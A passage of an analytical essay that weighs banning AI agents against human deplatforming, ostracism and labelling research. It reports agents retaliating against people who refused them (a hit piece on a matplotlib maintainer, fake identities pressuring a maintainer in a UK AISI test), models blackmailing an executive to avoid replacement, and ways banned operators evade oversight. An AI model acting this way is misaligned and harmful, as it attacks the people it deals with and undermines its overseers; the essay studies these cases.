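The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to seem rude enough to make people leave a discussion. Among Trump-site posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as leftists, the share of toxic ones rose by 42%. Members with the same username on both sites also became more toxic, by about 32% on average, so self-selection doesn't explain their increase. Over the following months, the increase shrank in the community as a whole, but not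 clearly among those members. The incels showed no significant change in toxicity.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that toxicity rose on the Trump site because Reddit's moderators no longer restrained it. They decline to say whether half as many posts from slightly nastier users would be an improvement. They do conclude that a platform that is going to ban a community should do it early, before the community has many members to take with it.

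Parler is the least favourable case for bans. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, which stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used browsing records that the audience research company Nielsen had collected from people who agreed to be tracked. The researchers compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites, meaning sites with looser rules that attract people with extreme views.

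| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Computer | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |

Overall use of fringe sites, including Parler, did not change significantly. Closing the site moved its users without reducing their numbers.

This method captures more than the others because it includes people who read without posting and covers ten other destinations, including Telegram and Gab. The study of the two Reddit communities followed each of them to only one website, so it counted anyone who went elsewhere as gone. Some of the contrast between the studies may therefore come from how much movement each could track. But Parler's users had also already chosen a fringe site once, and they lost it at a time of great political excitement, when several close substitutes were available. Someone who read r/The_Donald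 casually, alongside Reddit forums on unrelated subjects, had less reason to follow it to a new site.

### Banned people on fringe sites

Other researchers have looked on fringe sites for people banned from mainstream ones. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied Gettr, a close imitation of Twitter that opened in July 2021. Among Gettr's verified users, it found 454 whom Twitter had banned and 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. The two groups wrote about similar things for the same audience, so the users who still had accounts give a fair idea of what the banned users might have done without a ban.

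On an average day, 53% of the users banned from Twitter were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of those who still had Twitter accounts. Of the latter group, 69% were active daily on Twitter. In January 2022, the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, attracted many new users, and quit ten days later. Many people then left, but banned users who had joined the previous summer didn't leave any faster than before, because they had no alternative, or at least none they liked as much.

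But more time on Gettr did not make people noticeably more toxic. The banned users' posts had a median toxicity of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the comparison group's 0.04. The comparison group scored 0.09 on Twitter, more than twice its score on Gettr. Their most toxic tweets tended to be about political opponents, and Gettr had hardly any opponents to argue with. Mekacher and colleagues suspect that these users stayed on Twitter partly for the chance to confront opponents.

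An older study of a different site, Gab, is less reassuring. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues searched 29 million posts on Gab, which has very little moderation, for the usernames of people suspended from Twitter or Reddit. After using a classifier to remove coincidental matches, they linked about 3,100 suspended Twitter accounts and 5,200 suspended Reddit accounts to accounts on Gab. Where they could establish the dates, most of the users had opened their Gab account after their last activity on the old platform.

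These people posted more often each day on Gab than they had before. Those from Reddit became more toxic. Of those from Twitter, about 60% became slightly less toxic and 20% became much more toxic. An average would hide this difference, and the 20% are presumably the ones to worry about. But users from Twitter had far fewer followers on Gab, an average of 167 compared with 7,764 on Twitter, a drop of 98%.

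Mekacher and colleagues think the two studies' results may differ because toxicity depends on which site people move to rather than on the ban itself. That is plausible, but different kinds of people may also have chosen Gab, or Twitter may have banned them for different things. Neither study could check either possibility.

Neither study measures how often banned people move, because both include only those who turned up on the new site, usually under the same name. They leave out anyone who gave up social media after a ban. Suppose 100 equally active people are banned, ten become five times as active elsewhere, and the other 90 quit. Total activity halves, but a study of only those ten would find a fivefold increase.

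### The audience left behind

Most people who read a banned account aren't banned themselves. If the ban stops them from seeing harmful material, that may do more good than any change in the offender's behavior.

Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred leading members of hate organisations at once. Both researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which gave them access to records that outsiders can't see. They followed 26,359 people who had read or reacted to the removed members' posts. Before the removals, these people saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. Afterwards they saw roughly 10% fewer, and the drop remained when the researchers excluded what the removed members had written.

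The organisations' closest followers at first saw and wrote more hateful material, but within two months they too were seeing and writing less than before the rise. Thomas and Wahedi infer from the early rise that these followers had no other meeting place ready, since otherwise they would have become less active on Facebook straight away. This is reasonable, but the data cover only Facebook, and people can use two sites at once.

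After the attack on the Capitol, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) found that less misinformation circulated afterwards in a panel of more than 500,000 Twitter users. Only 1,361 people in the panel, about 0.25%, lost their accounts, according to Research Career's *De-platform effect checked*. People who had followed the banned accounts also passed on less misinformation. The news changed enormously in the same weeks, so it is hard to say exactly how much the bans contributed.

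Bans also seem to reduce interest in well-known people, even across the whole web. According to the Daily Dot, a study by Horta Ribeiro and other researchers of 165 bans affecting 101 online personalities found that Google searches for the banned person fell by 63% and visits to their Wikipedia page by 43%. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) found that after Twitter banned three influencers, their supporters on the site became less active and less toxic.

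Some followers of a banned user turn to other sites. In *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, Wei and Yang (2025) examined the browsing records of 12,400 American Twitter users in the first seven weeks of 2021. After Twitter banned Trump on 8 January, page views on 28 alternative social networks and news sites immediately rose by about 6%, then gradually declined. The increase in the use of alternative social networks was concentrated among readers of right-wing news. Among people who had read at least ten pages of such news in the first days of January, daily use of those networks rose by about 12 percentage points.

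Most people who started using the alternatives kept using Twitter as much as before, so Twitter's own traffic showed little sign of the move. A platform therefore can't measure displacement by counting the users it loses.

The length of a study can also affect its conclusion. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, estimated the political leanings of 1,778 accounts from the news links they shared. The users became more extreme right after the bans and drifted back towards the centre over the following year. Similar Reddit users showed no such pattern. A researcher who stopped in February 2021 would have reported that the bans polarised people. Even the later drift towards the centre is ambiguous, because conservatives were less likely to still be active on Twitter by April 2022. If the most extreme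 of them had left, the remaining users would look more moderate even if nobody had changed their mind.

### How much harm moves

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Studies of audiences mostly show less harm, while studies of banned people who resurface on fringe sites mostly show more activity, and the same ban can have both effects. The effects also depend on whether the platform closes a forum but lets its members stay, or removes the members themselves.

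In the earlier sum, exclusion prevents harm by real offenders only if r·m is below 1. Three of the cases allow a rough estimate of r·m, where r is the share of posts or visits that continued and m is the change in toxicity.

| Ban | r | m | r·m |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 0.45 | 1.42 | 0.64 |
| r/Incels | 0.27 | about 1 | about 0.27 |
| Parler | about 1 | not measured | unknown |

The first two bans appear to have reduced harm, since the remaining Trump supporters would have had to become 2.2 times as harmful, and the incels 3.7 times, to cancel the fall in activity. The estimates for r are probably too low, because members could also have gone to sites that the researchers didn't track. Whether closing Parler did harm or good depends entirely on m, that is, on whether its users found worse or milder material on the sites they moved to.

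Toxicity scores are also a poor measure of harm. Ali and colleagues mention that adding a full stop in the middle of the word "moron" once cut a sentence's toxicity score from 0.93 to 0.12. A polite message that gives someone's home address to a mob would score low as well.

None of these estimates includes the number of readers. Suppose a banned user writes three times as much on Gab and each post is twice as toxic, while their following shrinks by the average amount, from 7,764 to 167. If harm is proportional to the number of people who see the posts, it falls to about 13% of its previous level (3 × 2 × 167/7,764). If the harm comes from planning violence with a few friends, the lost followers make no difference, and the harm is six times as great. According to Binghamton University, Jeremy Blackburn, one of Ali's co-authors, warned for this reason that reduced reach is easy to misread,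 since a small hard core can still do damage.

### Where a banned agent can go

All of these studies followed people, and none tracked an excluded AI agent from one platform to another, so any values of r and m for agents are guesses. A model provider can't estimate them from the number of accounts it has banned, because it doesn't see what the operator does next with someone else's model.

Much of the benefit of banning people comes from their losing their audience, and this benefit carries over only to agents that need an audience. An agent that spreads propaganda or advertises a fraudulent product needs readers, and it loses most of them when a large network bans it. An agent that scans the internet for badly secured servers has no audience to lose, because it needs only a model, a connection and a target.

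Moving is also easier for software than for people. Many members of r/The_Donald probably never joined the new site because joining was a nuisance and they had other things to read on Reddit. An operator can move an agent to another service about as quickly as to a new account, but still has to care enough to do it. A hobbyist whose agent annoyed some Wikipedia editors might well give up, while somebody who makes money from fraud won't. If so, r will be lowest for the agents that do the least harm, and an average across all banned agents will overstate what bans achieve.

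The consequences depend a lot on where the agent goes. There are at least three kinds of destination.

- **Another provider.** The operator opens an account with a competitor. The new provider can still monitor the agent and ban it again, but unless providers share what they know, it starts with no record of past abuse.
- **An open model.** The operator downloads a model and runs it on their own or rented machines. No provider reads the requests or can cut off access, and the operator can try to train away the model's refusals.
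- **An unmonitored network.** The agent joins a site or private channel where other agents meet and nobody enforces any rules. It can trade tools and stolen data there, or recruit help.

Both the platform where an agent acts and the provider of its model usually oversee it. If a shopping site bans the agent, the provider's monitoring stays in place. The site's defences likewise remain if the provider bans the operator, but that ban may push the operator towards an open model, which would leave no provider monitoring the agent. For the third premise, provider bans therefore seem more worrying than platform bans, even though they have a wider effect.

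Switching to an open model can make an agent more or less dangerous. Suppose the old model refused one request in three and the open model never refuses, so the agent attempts 1.5 times as many attacks. If the open model is less capable and the agent's attempts succeed half as often, m = 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the open model is almost as capable and attempts succeed 90% as often, m = 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. The smaller the capability gap between open and commercial models, the less a provider's ban achieves against a determined operator.

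Some criminals run open models, and others buy illicitly resold access to commercial ones. This shows that these options are usable, but it doesn't show that bans drove anyone to them. Some attackers may have chosen open models from the start because they were cheap or private, in which case no ban displaced them. Resold access suggests that some people want commercial models but can't get them under their own names, or don't want to. This is consistent with bans and identity checks having some effect.

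Places without oversight also tend to have few potential victims. The Gettr study's comparison group kept returning to Twitter, where their opponents were. A fraudulent shopping agent similarly needs a market with shoppers, so a ban from every large market would leave it with few people to cheat. Bans offer much less protection against agents that can reach their victims directly, because an agent can plan on an unmonitored network and then email people anywhere.

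Closing a meeting place may work better on agents than excluding them one by one. After Reddit closed some forums, the people who had been reading them became less hateful, and language models are also influenced by what they read. An agent that stops reading a forum full of scams and hostile instructions might behave better for that reason alone, and one without long-term memory might change at once instead of over ten weeks. But the forum would still influence an agent whose memory files contain what it read there. An agent's operator may also have sent it to the forum on purpose.

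## Whether exclusion provokes retaliation

A banned agent might also attack whoever banned it. The fourth premise of the case against exclusion starts from the worry that rejection by itself makes agents hostile. This idea comes from about thirty years of psychological research on people.

### Ostracism in people

The psychologist Kipling Williams traces his interest in ostracism to a day in a park when a frisbee rolled up to him. He threw it back to the two strangers who owned it, and they threw it to him again. After a few minutes they began throwing it only to each other. This hurt more than he expected, and he based an experiment on the episode.

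In the computer version, Cyberball, researchers tell participants that they are playing catch online with two or three other people, but a program controls the other players. Some participants get the ball as often as the other players, while the rest get it once or twice at the start and then never again. The game lasts a few minutes, there is usually no money at stake, and the players never meet.

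Williams's model, which he set out in *Ostracism: A Temporal Need-Threat Model* (2009), has three stages.

1. Pain: being ignored hurts immediately. It threatens the needs to belong, to think well of oneself, to have some control, and to feel that one's existence matters. At this stage it makes little difference who did the excluding or why.
2. Response: the person thinks about what happened and tries to repair the damage. Someone who mainly wants to belong tends to conform or make themselves useful. Someone who mainly wants control or recognition may become aggressive, since an attack is hard to ignore. Later work added that some people simply withdraw for a while.
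3. Resignation: after months or years of exclusion, people stop trying and become isolated, helpless or depressed.

The evidence for the first stage, that exclusion makes people feel worse, is very strong. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies, covering 11,869 participants. Most of the studies used questionnaires about mood and needs. The average effect was more than 1.4 standard deviations, so a typical ostracised player felt worse than about 92% of included players.

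People feel bad even when they think a computer is excluding them. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2004), Zadro, Williams and Richardson told some participants that a computer controlled the other players, and those participants felt about as bad when excluded as the ones who thought they were playing with people. This result is not evidence of how an AI agent reacts when people exclude it.

The second stage matters more here, and the evidence for it is mixed. Williams, Cheung and Choi (2000) found that ostracised players were more likely to go along with a new group's wrong answers. In *If You Can't Join Them, Beat Them*, Twenge, Baumeister and colleagues (2001) found aggression instead. They told some students that nobody in their group wanted to work with them, or that a personality test predicted a lonely future. These students wrote harsher evaluations of a person who had insulted them. They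 also gave louder and longer blasts of noise to an opponent in a game, even one who had done nothing to them. The students were no harsher to somebody who had praised them. Bad news alone doesn't explain the effect, because students who were told to expect frequent accidents didn't become more aggressive.

Control seems to partly determine which of the two responses occurs. Warburton, Williams and Cairns (2006) left some people out of a game of catch, then exposed everyone to unpleasant noises and let half of the participants choose when each noise started. Everyone then decided how much hot sauce to give a stranger who disliked spicy food. Ostracised participants without control over the noise gave more than four times as much as any other group, while those with control were no more aggressive than people who had been included in the game.

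The chance of being accepted also affects how people respond to exclusion. Maner, DeWall and colleagues (2007) found that excluded people were keen to make new friends but not to befriend those who had rejected them. In a study by DeWall, Twenge and colleagues (2010), acceptance by just one other player made people less aggressive. This fits the public goods experiment described earlier, in which players who could return after one round came back more cooperative.

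#### How solid the aggression results are

The early aggression experiments had only a few dozen participants each, and small experiments from that period have often failed to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large. The noise test can also be scored in many ways, because researchers can combine the volume and length of the blasts differently. The psychologist Malte Elson found more than 150 scoring methods in 130 publications, which makes it easy to find an effect by trying several.

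Still, more recent work supports the basic finding. Quarmley and colleagues (2022) combined 19 results on aggression and found that rejection increased it by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. A typical rejected person was more aggressive than about 66% of people who weren't rejected. Rejected people were also less helpful on average, which counts against the idea that rejection mostly makes people try to please. But combining studies doesn't remove a bias that many of them share, and even if the estimate is accurate, the effect on aggression is less than a third as large as the effect on feelings.

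Rejection probably does make some people more aggressive, at least briefly and in a laboratory. Very little of the explanation carries over to software. Nobody has shown that AI agents have a need to belong that a ban could threaten, and the first stage of Williams's model may have no counterpart in them. Agents could still react aggressively to exclusion, because language models learn from a great deal of writing by people who felt rejected. Finding out whether they do requires observing how agents behave when they are excluded.

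### What agents did when people refused them

#### The matplotlib agent

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change that made one operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for rejecting the agent's code. The maintainers want a human involved in any new code, and they had set this task aside for beginners to practice on. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain depended too much on the computer running it to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

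The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It published the post on its own website and linked to it from the closed proposal. All of this took about two hours, according to the agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). In the log, the agent put Shambaugh's decision under "Obstacle encountered" and the post under "Counterattack", and listed "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among its lessons.

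The agent later apologised. The blogger DeepakNess quotes a second post in which it wrote that it was "de-escalating" and would do better about reading project policies. It continued to offer code to other projects. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its attack on him but not his own post.

Nobody disputes those events. What people dispute is how much a human had to do with them.

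The Decoder reported that the operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment". In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said the agent ran with very little supervision and switched between models from several companies. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it to "act more professional".

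The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", along with a rule against being an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed the attack, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an agent. He found that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence against a human doing everything by hand, but weaker evidence against the operator directing the attack, because the operator could send messages throughout and a single one could have been enough. Willison (2026), a programmer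 who writes about AI, made a similar point at the time, writing that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that it is also trivial to prompt one to do it.

This is a mild case of exclusion. Shambaugh declined one piece of work, but the agent kept its account and could still comment on the proposal. It had done nothing wrong except ignore a policy.

#### The Wikipedia agent

TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia blocked in March 2026, lost much more. But the order of events suggests that the block itself didn't prompt its complaint.

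Before the block, an editor had posted a string of characters that makes some Claude models stop responding, and the agent went quiet. Several days later, the administrator who had blocked it asked what it had been for, and the agent answered at length. The Wikipedian recounts that the agent filed its complaint only after an editor posted the string a second time, without effect. The agent cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and objected to the string, to an editor who had called it a "clanker", and to questions about its operator. It couldn't reach the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked uninvolved editors to file one for it.

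*The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the blog post that called the block fair, is mostly about these questions and the string. It is reproachful, but it concedes that wanting a human to hold responsible is reasonable. It doesn't attack anyone's character the way the matplotlib post did.

The operator was the technology chief of a financial software company. He told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about what had happened, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I'm Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). He also called the ban an overreaction. An editor found evidence that he had changed the agent's code between the two uses of the string, which would explain why the string failed the second time. So at least one person with a grievance was working on the agent while it was complaining, and the posts are weak evidence of what it would have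 done alone.

In one of the posts, on Moltbook, the agent warned other agents about the string. If those agents or their operators acted on the warning, the attempt to stop this agent made others harder to stop.

Less than two weeks after the block, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored their warnings and hidden its location. It stopped editing, and the editors blocked it. No complaint or blog post followed, and hardly anyone wrote about the case.

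#### Agents on Mastodon

Mastodon is a social network of independent servers, each with its own administrator and rules. On 7 September, jaz (2026), an administrator of the Welsh server toot.wales, described an agent that had appealed against its suspension. The agent argued that the server's policy prohibited four activities, such as mirroring content from elsewhere, and that it had done none of them. It also emailed the help line.

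The server then changed its policy to charge AI agents $100 for an account and $10 for each email. Nine days after the first post, jaz shared a message from another agent, Arkady, which had registered before reading the policy. Arkady wrote that it couldn't meet the terms, apologised, and asked for its account to be deleted. stux (2026), who runs the server mstdn.social, copied the charges the same day because agents had been ignoring a rule that barred them altogether.

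These agents took up volunteers' time, and an agent that can argue about rules all day is a nuisance. But suspended users are supposed to file appeals. Neither agent seems to have attacked anybody, and one left as soon as it understood the conditions. In Williams's terms, this behavior would be closer to conformity than aggression, though ostracism isn't needed to explain why an agent would follow a written policy.

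#### The AI Security Institute's test

The most serious case came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer noticed and refused.

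This agent seems to have behaved worse than the one in the matplotlib case, and the order of events was different. On the available evidence, it pressured the maintainer before anyone had shut it out. In the institute's statement, which Out-Law quotes, the agent applied the pressure "in an attempt to get the code approved" and was refused afterwards. The maintainer may have raised some objection earlier, but the account makes sense without one.

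The institute also warned that its own test design had encouraged the behaviour, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. The institute later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful.

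The test provides a comparison that the other cases lack. If an agent will pressure a gatekeeper to get past them, some of the hostility that follows a refusal would have happened without the refusal. The matplotlib agent may have attacked Shambaugh because he rejected it, or because he could still change the decision.

### Models facing replacement

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on replacement control the model's information and goals more closely. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional firm and can send messages without approval. It reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair.

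Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. An explicit instruction not to use personal information as leverage considerably reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

The researchers separately varied whether the firm's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions and whether the firm planned to replace the model. Some models blackmailed the executive even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal. In a related scenario, some leaked confidential documents because of a conflict over goals, with no threat of replacement. The blackmail stopped when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement. Either one can therefore be enough to lead a model to blackmail or leak, at least in an artificial scenario that leaves it few other options.

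The blackmail rate also depended on how artificial the story seemed. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was probably a test.

A model that would blackmail someone to avoid replacement might not do so to keep a forum account. The results also come from models that were current in early 2025. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that, by May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had completed this evaluation without blackmailing anyone.

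That is progress on this test, but Claude Mythos 5 made its fake accounts only two months later. That was a different task with different temptations, and newer models may also recognise this test's scenario, which researchers have discussed widely. When the Security Institute replayed its own incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether they attacked less because they behave better or because they suspected a test.

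### Why an agent might retaliate

An agent's hostility could have at least four explanations. None requires the agent to feel anything, and several may be true at once.

The first is imitation. A model trained on human writing has read many stories about people who were unfairly turned away and fought back. When its situation resembles the start of such a story, it may write the usual next part. The matplotlib agent's language fits this explanation well, since it talked of gatekeeping, discrimination and building a case for "AI contributor rights". Anthropic similarly attributes the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. In its experiments, training a model on documents about the model's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of such behaviour by more than two thirds. This is fairly good evidence that imitation plays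 some part, although the training may also have changed the model in other ways.

A blocked goal could also be enough to provoke retaliation. The agent wants its code merged, a person stands in the way, and public pressure might change that person's mind. On this account, the refusal matters only because it stops the agent, and a hostile post is just a means of applying pressure. The Security Institute's case fits best, since the pressure served the goal and began without any apparent rejection. The matplotlib case fits too, because the agent called the refusal an obstacle in its log and planned to appeal to other maintainers. Shambaugh's reason for refusing also left the agent no way to succeed by writing better code. But this explanation doesn't fit TomWikiAssist's blog well, because the agent wrote it after losing every means of returning, and accepted the block in it.

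The operator's instructions are another possible cause, whether they are a direct order or a standing personality. TomWikiAssist's operator may have given something close to an order. The matplotlib agent's operator denies giving one, but either told the agent not to stand down or let it keep a file that did. An agent with those lines in its prompt could start a fight without having a grievance. If the agent wrote the lines itself, the operator is more responsible for neglecting the agent than for directing it, though the effect on Shambaugh is the same.

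The last explanation is memory. An agent on OpenClaw starts each session fresh and relies on its memory files. If it has written "Fight back" among its lessons, it may start its next disagreement more hostile than it started its first. This explanation should worry platforms most, because it would make hostility accumulate with each ban.

There is little sign so far that agents retaliate over refusals they have kept in memory. The matplotlib agent attacked within hours of the refusal, too soon for old notes about it to have been the cause. It could have attacked again later, but Shambaugh reports no further attacks. The operator's advice to be more professional may have prevented them, or the apology may have been saved to memory alongside the war diary and outweighed it.

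An agent's own account of its reasons is not enough to establish why it acted. The Record reports that during the Security Institute's test, the smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning briefly refused to continue, with a message about not assisting with social engineering. The institute took this as a sign that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. A public blog post is even less reliable than written reasoning, because the agent wrote it to persuade readers.

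#### An experiment that could tell them apart

The four explanations lead to different predictions, which are easy to test in software. A researcher could give an agent a task in a simulated project, have the maintainer refuse its work, and count how often the agent attacks the maintainer. The researcher would then repeat the experiment with one thing changed.

| Change | What a large fall in attacks would suggest |
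|---|---|
| A technical fault blocks the work, with no refusal | The agent reacts to rejection, not just to a blocked goal |
| The maintainer refuses but offers another way to finish the task | The blocked goal was driving the attacks |
| The personality file has no combative lines | The operator's instructions were responsible |
| The researcher trains the model on stories of AIs that accept refusal | Imitation was responsible |
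| The researcher erases the agent's notes on earlier refusals | Memory was carrying the grievance forward |

The first change needs some care, because a fault gives the agent nobody to attack. The researcher could have a maintainer report the fault, so that both versions have a target. The last change needs agents that have already been refused several times.

If the true rates of attack were 10% in one version and 5% in another, the researcher would need about 430 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing the original and five changed versions would then take roughly 2,600 runs, which is a modest number for a study of language models, though it would be very large for a study of people.

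Until someone does this, the cases support a blocked goal and the operator's instructions as explanations more than imitation or memory. Imitation probably shapes the form the hostility takes, and may be why agents turn so readily to public denunciation. Memory is mostly a future risk.

### How often it happens

Nobody knows what share of refused agents retaliate. Stories about agents that attack people spread widely, while an agent that goes quiet gets only a brief mention on a noticeboard. In November 2026, nine months after the matplotlib incident, the researcher Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's post and was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

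The platform iLands gives a rough idea of how many rejections go unnoticed. Its agents have memories and relationships, and they must earn tokens to pay for their own computing. The founder put the number of agents at more than 27,000 in a statement posted by Smith (2026). At least six of them contacted Smith, a writer, within two days. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day, so one that earns nothing enters a recoverable sleep after 13 to 43 days.

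These agents should have more motive than most to turn hostile when people refuse them, because each refusal brings them closer to stopping and they can remember who refused. Yet *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes useless tasks followed by begging for money, and Smith complains of unwanted email. Most recipients presumably ignored the messages, which is different from banning the sender, and a few threats could easily have gone unreported. Even so, these accounts don't fit well with the idea that agents generally become hostile when people reject them.

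Even a low rate of retaliation could matter if the harm is large. With the figures used earlier (p = 0.8, h = 10, r = 0.5, m = 1.5, c = 5 and no deterrence), each exclusion gives a net gain of 1. If one excluded agent in twenty attacks the person who excluded it, and each attack does 20 units of harm, twice what a real offender would have done by staying, the gain is cancelled. Agents that a platform excludes by mistake can retaliate too, so more accurate flagging doesn't remove this harm.

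But only attacks that the exclusion causes should count. The Security Institute's test suggests that some agents would have attacked the same gatekeeper anyway to get what they wanted. If 4% of agents would have done so, exclusion adds one attack per hundred agents instead of five. An attack would then have to do 100 units of harm to cancel the gain.

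## Whether a bad label makes behaviour worse

An agent that never retaliates might still behave worse after a ban, because others now know it as an offender. This claim, the second half of the fourth premise, comes from labelling theory, a tradition in sociology.

### Where the idea comes from

The historian Frank Tannenbaum described this labelling process in *Crime and the Community* (1938). Boys think of breaking windows and stealing from pushcarts as play, but their neighbours see it as delinquency and in time come to see the boys themselves as bad. Police, courts and other children then treat them as bad, until the boys see themselves that way too.

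Edwin Lemert distinguished two stages of deviance in 1951. Primary deviance is rule-breaking that leaves a person's view of themselves unchanged, and nearly everyone does some of it. Secondary deviance begins when someone takes on the role of offender to cope with the problems that other people's reactions have created. A teenager who shoplifts once on a dare is engaging in primary deviance. If he loses his job because of the conviction and begins to steal for a living, he has moved to secondary deviance.

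In *Outsiders* (1963), Howard Becker argued that an act becomes deviant only when others apply a rule to it. A person can therefore be labelled deviant without having broken any rule, as in a false positive.

Bruce Link and colleagues (1989) proposed a more modest version of labelling theory, based on research on psychiatric patients. Most people learn early in life that others look down on the mentally ill. Those who later become patients expect rejection, so they hide their history or avoid company, and they lose jobs and friends as a result. The label can therefore harm them even if nobody rejects them.

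These accounts contain three routes from a label to worse behaviour:

- Self-image: people come to see themselves as offenders and act accordingly.
- Opportunities: employers and others turn them away, so crime becomes more attractive than honest work.
- Company: mainly other outcasts accept them, and they pick up those people's habits.

Only the first route requires the labelled party to have a self-image. The other two could apply to anything that depends on partners and learns from them, which may include an AI agent.

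### Tests on people

Florida has a law that comes close to separating the label from the punishment. A judge who puts someone on probation for a felony can withhold the formal finding of guilt, so that the person keeps their civil rights and can lawfully say they have no felony conviction. *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism* (Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues, 2007) followed 95,919 people who received probation between 2000 and 2002. Those with the felon label were significantly more likely to be convicted of another felony within two years. The difference was larger for women, white people and those with no conviction before age 30. Judges had withheld the label from about 60% of the group, and 19% of the whole group reoffended, according to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*.

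The main objection is that judges don't assign the label at random. They may well withhold it from people who seem unlikely to reoffend, and then the labelled group will reoffend more often even if the label has no effect.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 offenders are low-risk and 500 are high-risk, and that 10% of the low-risk group and 30% of the high-risk group will reoffend whether or not they are labelled. Judges label 100 of the low-risk offenders and 300 of the high-risk ones. Of the 400 with the label, 100 reoffend (10 + 90), or 25%. Of the 600 without it, 100 reoffend (40 + 60), or about 17%. The label appears to raise reoffending by half, although it has no effect.

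Researchers can adjust for what the court records contain, as Chiricos and colleagues did, but a judge also sees things the records leave out. A more convincing test needs people who got the label by chance.

#### Randomised trials with juveniles

*Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) reviews 29 trials covering 7,304 young people, most of them in the United States. In each trial, some juveniles went through the normal court process and the rest received an alternative, either a programme such as counselling or simple release. Nearly all the trials used random assignment, so the two groups should have started out about equally likely to reoffend.

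Court processing didn't reduce crime. At the longest follow-up, about a year on average, juveniles who went through court did worse than those who didn't, by 0.15 standard deviations. If 40% of the juveniles who didn't go through court got into trouble again, a difference of that size would mean that about 47% of those who did go through court got into trouble again.

Even an effect this small can cancel a modest gain from exclusion. In the earlier calculation, each exclusion gave a net gain of 1 when an excluded offender's remaining activity was 1.5 times as harmful as before (m = 1.5). If a label raised m by the same proportion, from 1.5 to about 1.76, exclusion would still prevent some harm by real offenders, but slightly less than the loss from mistaken exclusions. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion for software.

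The trials are weaker evidence that labels make behaviour worse than that leniency helps. Young people processed by the courts did noticeably worse than those sent to programmes that offered services (by 0.16 standard deviations), but barely worse than those who were simply released (by 0.04, which could easily be chance). If the label caused most of the harm, those who were simply released should have benefited too. Much of the gain may have come from the counselling.

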